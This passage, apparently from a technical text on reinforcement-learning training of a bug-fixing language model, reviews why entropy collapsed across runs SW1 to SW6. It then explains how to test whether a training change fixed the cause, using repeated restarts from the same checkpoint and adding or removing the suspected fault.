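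**Change.** The next run, SW2, added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Entropy then oscillated and settled at about 0.28.

The later runs suggest that clipping was only part of the problem. SW5, which held the learning rate constant, collapsed again at around step 20, even though the recipe had included Clip-Cov for several versions. SW6 stayed stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test, and it had learned to fix no new bugs. Verma concludes that the model solved too few problems to learn anything from this reward. In SW1, the rollouts within nearly every group therefore received identical rewards, and the clip did little to stop entropy from falling.

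It is unclear from the record which part of the change stabilized SW2. According to one chapter, each version changed a single thing, but according to the postmortem, SW2 was a bundle of fixes. The learning rate may also have dropped, from $10^{-5}$ in SW1 to between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, the range listed in an appendix for the later type of 14B run. If collapse times scaled as they did for Song and colleagues, a tenfold cut alone would have delayed the collapse from step 30 to about step 300, well past the end of SW6. The record also comes from one practitioner using two machines with eight GPUs each, and it covers a single run of each version.

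### Testing whether the change fixed the cause

If a run succeeds after being restarted with a changed setting, the change may not be the reason. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, one run of an 8B agent scored zero in three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, then recovered with no intervention and finished at 72.4%. If someone had lowered the learning rate at step 30, that change would have seemed to cause the recovery. A restart also draws new rollouts, which could explain the improvement, and a change that only delays the collapse looks like a fix if the run ends too soon.

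A better test is to restart several runs from the same checkpoint, some with the change and some without, and continue them well past the original point of failure. Suppose all three unchanged runs collapse and none of the three changed runs do. If the change had no effect and three of the six runs were going to collapse anyway, this split would occur by chance one time in 20, or one time in 70 with four runs of each kind. If only some of the unchanged runs fail, the test needs many more runs.

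A change can prevent the collapse without fixing its cause. For example, a lower learning rate can stabilize a run whose fault is a numerical mismatch. Identifying the cause requires removing only the suspected fault, then adding it to a healthy run. Zhong and colleagues did the first step with VeXact, and Marek and Ryabinin did the second by adding a mismatch to the engine's weights. The diagnosis is much more secure if the collapse disappears without the fault and returns with it, and the same signals move in the same order.
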